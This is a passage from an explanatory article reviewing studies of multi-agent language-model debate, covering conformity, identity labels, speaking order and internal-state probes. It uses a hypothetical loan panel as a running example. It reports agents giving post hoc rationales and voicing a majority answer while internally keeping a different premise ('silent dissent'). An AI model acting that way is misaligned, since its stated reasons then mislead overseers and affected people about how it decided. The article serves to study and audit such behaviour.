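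Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, compare the martingale result with an earlier proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can outperform a vote if at least one agent starts with a clearly correct response. They consider the two results compatible because debate among interchangeable agents neither helps nor hurts on average, but can spread a good answer when an agent introduces one. Their system has one agent answer first and consults others only if that agent seems unsure. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) concludes that panels can outperform both single agents and fixed ways of combining answers when the more competent agents have more influence.

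A reader can check some of these conditions from the log and the system's documentation, such as whether the first answers differed and whether the agents were copies of one model. The loan panel's first answers varied, but its three agents were copies of one model, and nobody had trained them to debate or to report their confidence. We therefore have little reason to expect its discussions to improve its decisions on average.

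### Changes that need no discussion

Hao and colleagues tracked individual answers as well as averages. They put 4,900 exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. All five copies gave the same answer to 79% of the questions, so the researchers held no discussion on those. This left 1,040 disputed questions with complete records, or 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again in three separate runs, each starting from its first answer. In one run it reconsidered alone, in another it saw only its peers' answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

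| What happened to the first answer | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed when the agent reconsidered alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Held alone, but changed to a peer's answer when the agent saw bare answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Changed to a peer's answer only when the agent saw reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Followed some other pattern | 143 | – | – | – |
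| Never changed | 1,687 | – | – | – |

Agents changed more answers with no peers than in the next two rows combined. This is partly due to the order of sorting. An answer that an agent changed alone goes in the first row, even if a peer's argument would also have persuaded the agent. A change is counted as due to reasoning only if the agent kept its answer both alone and after seeing bare answers. Without any sorting, agents changed 37.0% of their answers alone, 46.9% after seeing bare answers and 50.6% after seeing reasoning.

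Chance also plays a part, since each agent had only one run of each kind. On a separate set of science questions, Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o each question three times in exactly the same way, and 22% of the pairs of answers disagreed. Some of the 487 changes credited to reasoning may be random variation too, so 487 isn't a reliable count of the cases in which reasoning mattered, or even a firm minimum.

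Other models behaved very differently. Five copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed on only 141 of the 4,900 questions, and they changed 11.9% of their answers to those questions when they reconsidered alone. Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1% of its answers to disputed questions when it reconsidered alone, but only 47.8% after seeing its peers' bare answers. Seeing those answers seems to have made it more likely to keep its own. In a transcript, this effect would appear only as an unchanged answer.

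The group results show most clearly why averages can mislead. Across all 4,900 questions, a majority vote on the agents' first answers was right 76.22% of the time. This rose to 77.35% after the agents reconsidered alone, and was also 77.35% after they read their peers' reasoning. Hao and colleagues compared the last two sets of verdicts question by question and found that 107 were right only with peer reasoning and 107 were right only when the agents reconsidered alone, which left the average unchanged.

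Some of these 214 differences may have had causes other than peer reasoning, because two runs without peers would also have produced some different verdicts. Hao and colleagues don't report such a comparison. Asking the agents to reconsider alone had changed 130 majority verdicts from wrong to right and 75 from right to wrong. The averages could be equal whether peer reasoning decided many verdicts or only a few.

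The first ballot helped predict which answers would survive. Among agents that began with the right answer and kept it when answering alone, those that agreed with three of their four peers switched to a peer's wrong answer 6.3% of the time after seeing only the peers' answers. Those that agreed with none switched 68.4% of the time. When the agents also saw reasoning, the rate was almost unchanged for the first group, at 6.5%, but rose to 95.9% for the second.

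Part of this pattern could arise because right answers get less support on harder questions, so Hao and colleagues also varied the head count themselves. They showed four invented peer answers, with no reasoning, to each of 250 agents that had begun with a wrong answer and kept it when alone. When none of the four answers was right, 5.6% of the agents switched to the right answer. The figure rose to 14.0% with one right peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A head count can evidently change an agent's answer without any argument, though other parts of a real message might also persuade it.

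### Arguing without moving

Qian used 50 opinion questions from international surveys rather than exam questions, which have right answers that an agent may recognise once a peer points them out. Committees of two or three agents, running on recent models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Thinking Machines, discussed the survey questions. At each turn, the software prompted the speaker to seek common ground or to stress-test every position, or left the tone open. The speaker also labelled how far it agreed with the message it was answering.

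Instructions about tone greatly changed the conversation. Under friendly instructions, 70.7% to 96.3% of replies reported strong agreement, depending on the committee, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. Another model rated the replies without seeing the agents' own labels and matched them 82% to 92% of the time, so the instructions had changed the arguments as well as the labels. Yet Qian found that an agent's choice at its last turn was the same as its choice before the debate in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases.

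Two agents debated the statement that university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Both completely disagreed with it from the start. One agent, instructed to be hostile, attacked two of the other's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. The other accepted both objections and dropped the claim about rights from its stated reasons, but it still completely disagreed with the statement.

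Since those two agents agreed from the beginning, they had no dispute to settle. This was probably common, because with no instruction about tone, agents reported strong agreement in 65% to 92% of replies. Qian therefore ran another test in which one agent of a pair received a private instruction to oppose the message it was answering. The share of the other agent's replies that leaned towards disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but that agent changed its choice in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction.

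Agents often changed their choices when they conceded. When an agent reported strong agreement with a peer's objection, it switched every time in committees made up only of OpenAI models and 55% of the time in mixed ones. The sample had only 55 such turns, so these rates are rough. Agents that kept disagreeing switched at most 3.1% of the time. An outright concession in a transcript is therefore a much better sign that an agent changed its choice than a heated exchange is.

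An agent may stick to its first answer partly because that answer becomes part of the text it reads later. Qian measured the probability that Qwen3.8-27B gave to the option it had chosen. This was 45.9% when the model had only the question, and 93.0% once the prompt included its own answer and the start of the discussion. It barely changed in later turns. Qian attributes the increase to the model having stated an answer, although the first figure may also be low because the model had to respond without reasoning.

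### A belief outside the transcript

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, suggest that agents may also be influenced by a belief that never appears in their messages. They start from two older models of opinion in human groups. In the DeGroot model, people move towards the average opinion of those they listen to. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a pull back towards each person's first opinion. In both models, nobody can end up outside the range of opinions the group started with.

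Language models sometimes do. In one run, three copies of Llama-3.1-70B began by giving COVID a probability of about 0.60 as the diagnosis for a set of symptoms, and the figure later reached 0.93. To allow for this, Pokharel and Dantu give each agent a hidden belief, called its anchor. With one neighbour, the rule is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α(nₜ − xₜ) + β(b − xₜ)

where xₜ is the probability the agent gives to a diagnosis in round t, nₜ is its neighbour's probability, b is the anchor, and α and β set the strength of the two pulls. Suppose the agent and its neighbour are both at 0.60, the anchor is 0.95 and β is 0.34, which was about the average for Llama. The neighbour exerts no pull because the two already agree, but the anchor raises the agent's probability to 0.60 + 0.34 × 0.35, or about 0.72.

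The anchor rule has more adjustable numbers than the older rules, so it will always fit past data better. Pokharel and Dantu therefore fitted it to two runs of each case and used it to predict a third. For Llama, the anchor rule accounted for 44% of the variation in how opinions changed between rounds, compared with about 5% for the older rules. For Qwen3-32B it did no better than the older rules, and for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b it did much worse. The study covered ten cases of one diagnosis task, and Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that the positive result rests on one model. They also inferred the anchors from the probabilities the agents reported, without looking for them inside the model.

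Rising confidence has simpler explanations. In the counting model, an agent at 2/3 that reads one matching answer from a peer moves to 3/4, higher than either of them began, without any hidden belief. Agents may also grow more confident each time they are asked the same question, which a control without peers could show. Pokharel and Dantu compared their rule only with the two older models, so they haven't ruled out either explanation.

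If anchors exist, first ballots are a less reliable guide to whether a verdict was fixed in advance. The agents' first answers could differ from a fixed verdict, because their anchors would draw them to it over several rounds. The transcript would then seem to show the agents gradually persuading one another, even though they were already heading for that answer.

### When the discussion ends where it began

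If the lender decides by majority, the loan panel's first ballot was already enough to refuse the loan. The decorator should therefore look for the cause in A's and B's first answers, and in the file and instructions they received, before looking in the later paragraphs about unstable income. Researchers compare juries' first ballots with their verdicts for a similar reason.

She still can't infer that the discussion had no effect, since A or B might have switched to approval without it. She also can't infer from the early majority that A and B gave their real reasons in the first round, since they could have come up with those reasons after deciding, too.

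Suppose the lender replies that it tested the panel on 1,000 past applications and that discussion made no difference to the share of good decisions. That would be a good reason to drop the discussion and save money, since discussion used 57% more text than reconsidering alone in Hao and colleagues' experiment. But it wouldn't answer the decorator's question, because the discussion could have corrected 50 bad decisions and turned 50 good ones bad, possibly including hers.

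Only rerunning her file with and without discussion could show whether the discussion affected her chances. If the panel refused her in 70 of 100 runs with discussion and 68 of 100 without, the discussion made little difference. If it refused her in only 40 of the 100 runs without discussion, the discussion made refusal much more likely, even though many of the transcripts would begin and end with a majority for refusal.

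## When an agent changes its answer, what changed it?

Rerunning the loan panel without discussion can show whether the messages made agent C more likely to refuse. It can't show whether C responded to the argument about income, to the two votes for refusal, or to the fact that the messages came from other agents. It also can't show whether C's own paragraph about income helped it decide. Batra and colleagues ran a set of experiments that separate these possibilities.

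The researchers put 2,400 questions to panels of three identical agents. A third tested knowledge and reasoning, a third tested moral and political judgement, and a third tested safety, including whether agents refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones such as "How do I crack open a beer?" For 700 of the questions, such as whether legislators should face strict term limits, the researchers set no correct answer. They used three models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Anyone can download these models and access their internal probabilities and activations, which the experiments require. The agents in each panel first answered independently and then debated for three rounds. In the no-peer control, the agents reconsidered alone for three rounds.

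### Stopping an agent before it writes

In these debates, an agent writes its reasoning and then a line giving its final answer. Batra and colleagues took the responses in which an agent had changed its answer since the previous round, leaving out questions with numerical answers. They restarted the agent from the point where it had read the round's messages but written nothing, and inserted the start of the final-answer line so that it had to answer before writing any reasoning. If this forced answer matched the new answer in the agent's original response, they counted the change as already fixed.

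| Model | Changes already fixed, debate | Changes already fixed, no-peer control | Forced answer matches once all the reasoning is restored, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% | 94.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% | 86.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% | 97.0% |

Agents that changed their answers after reading their peers' responses often had the new answer before they wrote anything, while agents that changed their answers alone usually reached the new one only after they had written something. The difference was clear for Qwen and Gemma. On about 87% of the questions that produced changes under both conditions, their new answers were present before writing more often in debate than when they worked alone. For Llama, the figure was 64%.

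A model forced to answer also loses the extra computation that writing allows. To check whether this mattered, the researchers had Qwen answer after the sentence "Let me work through this carefully", repeated to the length of the missing reasoning. The rate barely changed in debate (62.9%) and fell somewhat in the control (15.6%), so the gap remained. They then replaced this filler with reasoning that Qwen had written for a different question on a similar subject. With this text, the rates were 52.6% in debate and 48.0% in the control, so the gap almost vanished.

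Batra and colleagues take this to mean that text that merely looks like reasoning isn't enough to preserve the gap. But the gap closed mainly because the rate in the control more than doubled, while the rate in debate fell by only 13 points. Most of the 2,400 questions have just two options, so anything that makes an agent less committed to its old answer will tend to produce the new one. The borrowed reasoning may have confused the agents so much that their answers were close to random. The control therefore provides little evidence about how much relevant reasoning matters, though the main result doesn't depend on it.

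About a third of the changes on Qwen, and about half on the other two models, were not yet fixed when the agent finished reading. In some of these cases the agent probably worked out its new answer as it wrote. The forced-answer test also misses some changes, since even with all its reasoning restored, Llama's forced answer failed to match 13% of the time. On Qwen, every change on a small set of factual questions was fixed by the time the agent finished reading, compared with 75% to 78% on moral trade-offs and ethical principles. This fits the earlier evidence that models settle recall questions before they reason.

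An early answer also doesn't prove that the later writing had no effect, because the agent might have changed its mind as it wrote. There is little sign that this happened often. Among agents that kept their old answers, the forced answer already matched the old one 97% to 99% of the time, so few of them had leaned towards a different answer and then returned to the old one while writing. However, many of those agents would have had peers who agreed with them and gave them no reason to waver.

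### The argument and the answer

To find out which part of a message sways an agent, Batra and colleagues took first-round cases in which at least one peer disagreed and prepared four versions of what the agent read. One had the peers' full responses, one only their final-answer lines, one their reasoning without those lines, and one no peer responses. For each version, they measured how strongly the model leaned towards the peer's answer over its own.

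They measured this in logits. If an agent gives the peer's answer a probability of 20% and its own 80%, the odds of switching are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Logits are the natural logarithm of these odds, so a shift of one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.72. On Qwen, the peers' bare answers shifted the odds by 0.59 logits, their reasoning by 1.31, and their full responses by 1.95. For an agent that starts at 20%, these shifts would raise the chance of switching to about 31%, 48% and 64%.

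Reasoning therefore accounted for 1.31/(1.31 + 0.59), or 69%, of the combined effect of the two parts on Qwen. Its share was 60% on Gemma and, for questions about values, 66% on Llama. These shares are approximate because the separate effects of the two parts don't always add up to the effect of the full message. On Llama, the full message's effect was 0.69 logits larger than the sum, as though the argument and answer reinforced each other. On Gemma, it was 0.43 logits smaller.

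So an agent's decision can depend on the reasoning it reads but only a little on the reasoning it then writes. A paragraph that had little effect on its writer's decision can still change another agent's. A may have settled on refusal before it wrote about unstable income, but what it wrote may have changed C's answer. C may also have decided before it wrote its own paragraph, but A and B would read that paragraph in the next round.

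When C cites income, it names the right cause if A's argument changed its answer, but gives a post hoc rationale if the two votes for refusal did. Forced answers can't distinguish these cases, because in both C refuses before it writes. Distinguishing them requires altering what C read.

Removing the final-answer line doesn't fully separate a peer's argument from its vote. An argument that someone's income is too unstable for a fixed repayment makes it obvious that the writer would refuse, so some of the 1.31 logits may reflect how the peer voted. Hao and colleagues provide better evidence. They kept a peer's wrong answer the same and added a plausible wrong argument for it. Adoption of the answer rose in all three models they tested, including from 64% to 87% in GPT-4o. However, the cases were chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to sway, and adding the argument also made the message longer.

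In their main experiment, Hao and colleagues attributed about twice as many changes to bare peer answers as to reasoning, which seems to point the other way. But they attributed a change to reasoning only when bare answers had failed to produce one. Suppose an agent's odds of switching are 0.6. A bare answer worth 0.59 logits raises them to 1.08, just above even, so the change counts as a response to the bare answer, even though the reasoning would have raised the odds further, to 2.2. The effect of bare answers also varied by subject. They shifted Qwen by 2.1 logits on academic reasoning questions, which came mostly from the exam set that Hao and colleagues used, but had no effect on questions about deception.

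Batra and colleagues also traced how the messages affected the decision inside each model. Language models draw on earlier text mainly through a mechanism called attention. Blocking all attention to the disagreeing peers' messages removed their entire effect on Llama and Gemma, but only 80% of it on Qwen, because most of Qwen's layers carry earlier text forward in a running memory that the block doesn't affect. In another test, the researchers copied a sender's activations into a receiver instead of passing on the sender's words. This moved the receiver at most about 11% as far as the words did.

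All three models are small, and larger ones may use written reasoning differently. Qian partially checks this with a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The model rated its agreement with its own earlier statement of its position after reading either a peer's argument or neutral filler. After a peer's objection, its most likely rating dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, but the probability of its chosen option hardly changed. Inkling, the other model in this test, rarely lowered its rating.

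### Whose words they are

In a debate prompt, the software usually labels one response as the agent's own and the others as its peers'. Batra and colleagues swapped the texts under these labels without changing their wording. Labeling a text as the agent's own rather than a peer's increased its influence by 0.75 logits on Qwen, 1.09 on Llama and 1.30 on Gemma. The shift on Gemma multiplies the odds by about 3.7. Moving the response within the prompt had almost no effect, at about 0.03 logits or less.

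Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, found the reverse. In their debates, each agent saw its own previous answer and one peer's, either with the usual labels or without any. On medical exam questions where the two answers differed, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the peer's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% when the answers were labelled. Without labels, the figures were 51% and 49%. The labels shifted choices toward the peer's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

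Choi and colleagues explain this by extending the counting model to let an agent's own answer and a peer's add different amounts of weight. For example, an agent might start with a weight of 2 on each answer. If its own labelled answer adds 1 and the peer's adds 3, the total weight is 8 and the agent's chance of adopting the peer's answer is (2 + 3)/8, or 62.5%. Without labels, each answer adds the same amount and the chance is 50%.

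In this model, swapping the labels and removing them both measure the gap between the same two weights, so the two studies should agree on which weight is larger. They disagree even on Llama-3.1-8B, which both used. Timing may be one reason, since Batra and colleagues forced an immediate answer, while Choi and colleagues let the agents write first. The number of peers and the wording of the prompts may also matter.

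Labels could also have opposing effects. An agent may keep an answer because it is labelled as its own, or abandon it because a peer's answer is labelled as a challenge. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed them advice supposedly from another model. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer, and 32.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". Part of this gap is expected because a model that can't see its first answer is partly starting again. The models also gave too much weight to opposing advice compared with supporting advice. Running both label tests on the same prompts would show which effect is stronger, and when.

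The labels can change a verdict without changing any argument. Removing them from Choi and colleagues' medical debates made Qwen2.5-32B 64% less likely to abandon a right answer for a peer's wrong one, but only 15% less likely to accept a peer's correction.

Descriptions of the sender can have a similar effect. In another experiment, Batra and colleagues described a peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. Changing an ordinary person's record from poor to strong shifted the reader towards that peer's answer by 0.56 logits on Qwen, 0.88 on Llama and 1.91 on Gemma. When the record was unknown, describing the peer as a professor instead of an ordinary person shifted the reader by 0.08 logits on Qwen, 0.01 on Llama and 0.79 on Gemma. In all three models, a professor with a poor record had less influence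 than a peer with no description.

The models reasonably gave more weight to an agent's record than to its rank, since a good record is a reason to trust a source. But the record in these prompts was only an invented phrase. If the lender's software introduced A as an underwriter with a strong record, that phrase could help turn C's approval into a refusal, whether or not A had ever assessed a loan. The log of messages might not include the phrase.

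### Who speaks first

Speaking order determines whether an agent has its own answer before it reads another agent's. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen had pairs of models judge everyday disputes simultaneously, GPT-4.1 rarely changed its first verdict. It did so in 3.1% of disputes when paired with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6% when paired with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Claude changed its first verdict in 28% and Gemini in 41%.

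GPT-4.1 apparently adopted many of Claude's verdicts when it spoke second. The two models agreed in 66% of disputes when they gave their first verdicts simultaneously, but when Claude spoke first, nearly 90% of the debates ended in agreement within a round. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, only about 40% did, which suggests that Claude disagreed more often when it answered after GPT-4.1 than when it answered independently.

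Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to all these debates. For GPT-4.1, having given a verdict in the previous round raised the log-odds of giving it again by 2.11. Each peer that had already given a verdict in the current round raised the log-odds of GPT-4.1 giving the same one by 2.16. For Claude, this peer effect was only 0.05. GPT-4.1 thus seems to take its first verdict from whoever spoke before it and then keep it. This is consistent with Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, in which seeing its own earlier answer made a model more likely to keep it.

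The debates don't show whether GPT-4.1 was following Claude's verdicts or Claude's explanations, because it always read them together. Instructions also affected how often GPT-4.1 changed its verdicts. The standard prompt told the models not to change a verdict just to reach consensus. When the researchers emphasized consensus more, and the models gave their verdicts simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its verdicts about five times as often against Claude and eighteen times as often against Gemini.

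Comparing the verdict with the first ballot therefore works only if the agents cast that ballot separately. In a turn-taking debate, earlier speakers have already influenced a later speaker's opening answer. If the loan panel had taken turns, with A first and C last, C might have refused from the start, and the three agents would have appeared to agree all along.

An agent's opening statement may depend on who else is in the group. In *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) compared agents' private answers with what they said in a group. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo agents different nationalities and put them in groups of five. Each agent answered a survey question about international relations in private, joined a discussion, then answered again in private. The agent that opened the discussion had an outsize influence on the group's conclusion. Its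 opening message also often differed from the answer it had first given in private, though at that point it knew only who the other participants were and had not heard from them.

Agents that spoke first changed their answers more often in groups whose private opinions were more varied, although they hadn't seen those opinions. Baltaji and colleagues interpret this as conformity to perceived peer pressure. But they had no control in which an agent answered twice without a discussion, and the model may also give unstable answers to questions that divide the nationalities.

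The same problem affects their comparison of private and public views. Some agents voiced one opinion in the discussion and then returned to their original opinion in private, which Baltaji and colleagues also count as conformity. This happened even when all five agents began with the same private opinion. For agents in those groups who ended with that opinion, an average of 71% of the views they voiced during the debate differed from it, compared with 43% for lone dissenters facing four opponents. Peer pressure is a poor explanation when no agent privately disagreed at the start. Errors in the automatic summaries of what the agents said may account for some of the mismatch.

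After the debates, 15.6% of the agents' private opinions matched neither any agent's first answer nor anything said in the discussion, so they could not have come from a message in the transcript. Among agents told to collaborate instead of debate, the figure was 8.9%. These opinions could be the result of random variation, or of an agent losing track of its assigned nationality in a long conversation.

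### How three agents come to agree

When agents all read one another's responses, their answers tend to converge. In Batra and colleagues' panels that began with a 2–1 split, as the loan panel did, debate produced unanimity two to three times as often as having each agent reconsider alone. The original majority's answer prevailed in 73% to 83% of these unanimous groups, depending on the model, as it did in the loan panel. The other groups united behind a different answer.

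Debate improved accuracy only slightly over a majority vote on the first answers, by 1.2 points on Qwen and Gemma and by an uncertain 0.5 on Llama. It had a larger effect on how often all three agents agreed on a wrong answer, which rose by 3.1 points on Qwen, 3.6 on Gemma and 7.4 on Llama compared with the no-peer control, reaching 19.2% of questions on Llama. When the first majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama panels ended up unanimous on that wrong answer 76% of the time after debate, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama without peers.

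A unanimous panel is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. For three agents, the earlier formula for equivalent independent voters becomes

3/(1 + 2ρ)

If the correlation ρ between the agents' being right is 0.9, they are equivalent to 3/2.8, or about 1.07, independent voters. Batra and colleagues obtained 1.07 for all three models after three rounds of debate. But the no-peer control gave only 1.27 to 1.62, so the agents had lost most of their independence before the debate, because copies of one model tend to find the same questions easy or hard. Debate made a larger difference on questions where the first answers had conflicted. After twelve rounds, the agents were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 voters on those questions, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control.

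A high correlation limits what the lender can infer from a unanimous decision. If the decorator objects that C originally approved her loan, the lender can't reply that three assessors independently found her income too unstable. The correlation is not a fault in itself, because a debate that brought every agent to the right answer would also produce one.

In the twelve-round debates, 94% to 99% of the panels that began in disagreement ended unanimous, compared with about 36% in the control. Few agents were still changing their answers late in the debates. Between the sixth and eleventh rounds, the debating agents produced about eight million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), while the results changed by half a percentage point. Llama's responses grew longer over the debate, and their rate of references to other agents rose from 39% to 60%.

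## Does written agreement mean the agents agree?

Three agents that all write "refuse" may agree less than they appear to in the transcript. C may have joined the majority while its internal state still contained the reasons for its earlier answer. Or all three may have refused for very different reasons. Researchers have looked for the first problem by examining models' internal states, and for the second by comparing the reasons of agents that gave the same answer.

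### Giving in while keeping the premise

Ni and Zou (*Silent Dissent*, 2026) first tried to read an agent's preferred answer, a multiple-choice letter, from its activations. To test the method, they had a coordinator order agents to report a particular letter regardless of their own answer. The agent's own letter should still have shown up in the activations, but it ranked first in none of 1,000 cases, so they looked for a fact behind the answer instead.

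The researchers asked questions that take two steps to answer, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands?" The agent has to identify Spain, which nobody mentions, before it can answer Madrid. The agent first answered alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again. The researchers checked whether the middle fact (here, Spain) was still active inside the model as it began its second answer.

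They used two tools for this, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. A language model's last step turns the final layer's activations into a score for every word or word fragment it could write next. The logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer, which shows roughly what the model would write if it stopped there. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which converts the earlier layer's activations into the final layer's form before applying the same step. The conversion uses the average effect of small changes at the earlier layer on the model's later output. The Jacobian lens picks out words the model is ready to use at some point, including words it never writes.

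In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, a Claude model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The Jacobian lens showed "spider", although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

Ni and Zou recorded how often the middle fact ranked among the top 100 of more than 128,000 possible words and fragments, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated name. A score of 0.85 means the middle fact's rate was 85 percentage points higher than the unrelated name's. The scores below are for agents that gave in to their peers, first with their own earlier answer in view and then with that answer hidden.

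| Model | Gave in | Middle fact above control | Gave in, own answer hidden | Middle fact above control, own answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, agents that stated the majority's answer still represented the middle fact behind their own answer. Ni and Zou call this silent dissent. On the same records, the logit lens scored no more than 0.06. But the signal is often weak. If the middle fact has to rank in the top 10 instead of the top 100, the score for Qwen3.5-4B drops to 0.12 and the scores for the other three models drop to zero.

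The peers also influenced more than what the agents said. On the same questions, the score was lower when an agent gave in than when its peers had agreed with its right answer. It was 89% of that level in Qwen3.5-4B, 52% in Qwen3.6-27B, 28% in Gemma and 6% in Llama. Agents that gave in represented a middle fact that would lead to the peers' answer, even though no peer had stated one.

Hiding the agent's earlier answer tests whether the model was working backwards from it, since the model could get Spain from "Madrid" in the prompt. Working backwards probably explains part of Qwen3.5-4B's high score, which fell by about half when the answer was hidden. But the middle fact was still present in all four models, so they could work it out from the question alone. Hiding the answer also made Qwen3.5-4B eleven times as likely to give in, a much larger change than Kumaran and colleagues found when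 they hid Gemma 3 12B's first answer.

### A premise is not a belief

Ni and Zou stress that an agent can represent a premise without believing it. To believe that the Sagrada Familia is in Spain, an agent would at least have to connect the two and be disposed to rely on that connection. The Jacobian lens lists words without showing how the model relates them, so "Spain" might be part of "it is in Spain" or of "it is not in Spain after all".

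The model may also work out the middle fact whenever it reads the question, regardless of which answer it then accepts. Someone who has just accepted a guide's claim that a famous church is in Italy might still think of Spain on hearing its name. In one version of the experiment, the agent heard from its peers before answering for the first time, so it had no earlier answer to give up. Agents that gave the peers' answer still represented the right middle fact in all four models.

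*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) comes somewhat closer to measuring belief. It uses the Jacobian lens to look for words related to falsehood while a model goes along with a false statement in its prompt. Such words would be better evidence of dissent than "Spain", but the readings gave no evidence that the model took the statement to be false.

A model can also represent a word without that word affecting what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the readings whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. They then replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

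Ni and Zou therefore tested whether the middle fact could still affect the answer. They took agents that had given in and pushed their activations towards the original middle fact just before they answered. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases, compared with 8% for a push towards an unrelated name. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%, and their margins of error touch. The push had no effect in Gemma or Llama. Pushing directly towards the original answer worked in all four models, so the technique was sound. But they chose the best strength of push after seeing the results, which biases the Qwen figures upwards.

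Even in the Qwen models, this shows only that an agent could still infer Madrid from Spain when the middle fact was strengthened. It doesn't show that the agent was withholding an answer it preferred. In Gemma, strengthening the middle fact didn't restore the answer, even though the fact was about as easy to read as in Qwen3.6-27B.

A low score also doesn't show that an agent was persuaded. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a particular answer regardless of what they believed, their scores fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other models, though nobody had given them a reason to change their minds. They may have skipped working out their own answer because they had no use for it.

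It is also unclear how common silent dissent is when the peers are real agents. Ni and Zou had three copies of each model debate up to 200 facts that the model knew. With Llama, 29 agents dropped a right answer for a peer's wrong one, and they still represented the original middle fact, at 0.20 above control. The other models produced six, three and two such cases, too few to analyse.

In the first round of these debates, a vote based on internal readings was no more accurate than a vote on stated answers for any of the four models. For Qwen3.5-4B, the internal vote was right 71% of the time and the stated vote 76%. The internal vote might have been more accurate if silent dissenters had often been right.

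The lender would struggle to use this method on agent C. The method needs a question with a known middle step that has a short name, and the model must already know the answer. A judgement that an income is too unstable has no middle step like Spain to look for. Only 3% to 9% of the facts Ni and Zou started from met their conditions for any one model.

### Same answer, different reasons

Agents can also agree on an answer while giving different reasons for it. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) describes three agents that all recommend atropine for a patient whose heart is beating too slowly. One writes that the drug stimulates a receptor that speeds up the heart, another that it blocks a receptor that slows the heart down, and the third that it stops an enzyme from breaking down a chemical messenger. Only the second is right about how atropine works, but a vote would count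 all three as agreeing.

To measure such differences, Wang and Yang took the agents that had voted for the winning answer and split each one's reasoning into steps. They compared every step from one agent with every step from another. One language model checked each pair for contradiction, and contradictory pairs scored −1. A second model scored the remaining pairs by how similar they were in meaning, with 1 for identical. Each step kept its highest score.

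Wang and Yang applied this to three copies of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that debated 499 medical questions for one round. The share of steps whose best match was a contradiction fell from 0.144 in the agents' first answers to 0.054 in their second, and average similarity fell from 0.801 to 0.769. They call this the consistency illusion, because the agents contradicted one another less even though their reasoning had less in common. On a second set of 500 questions with four options each, contradictions fell by a similar amount but similarity barely changed.

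The fall in contradictions may be partly due to which questions the researchers could measure. They had to exclude any question on which all three agents gave different answers, because there was no agreement to examine. This happened on 5.6% of questions before the debate and 14.2% after it. The excluded questions were probably harder than average, so leaving more of them out could have lowered the rate of contradictions.

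Wang and Yang therefore recalculated the figure with the missing questions included. If every step on those questions had been a contradiction, which is an extreme assumption, the rate after debate would be 0.188, higher than the 0.161 for agents that voted without debate. If the missing questions had the same rate as the agents that didn't debate, the figure would be only 0.069. For debate to have made no difference, about 80% of the steps on the missing questions would have to be contradictions. The fall is probably real, though smaller than it first appears.

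More seriously, Wang and Yang's formula counts a step as contradictory only if it conflicts with everything the other agent wrote, so it can miss the conflict in the atropine example. Suppose one agent writes that atropine blocks a receptor, and another writes two steps, first that the patient's heart is too slow and then that atropine stimulates a receptor. The first agent's step contradicts the claim about stimulation, which scores −1, but it might score 0.6 for similarity with the step about the slow heart. The formula uses the best match, 0.6, and counts no contradiction.

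Low similarity is also weak evidence that agents reasoned differently. Three medically trained people rated 50 pairs of agreeing agents from 1 to 5, where 4 meant the same core reasoning and key facts. The third of the pairs with the lowest combined similarity scores still received an average rating of 4.00. Some pairs that chose different answers had high similarity scores because they used the same medical vocabulary.

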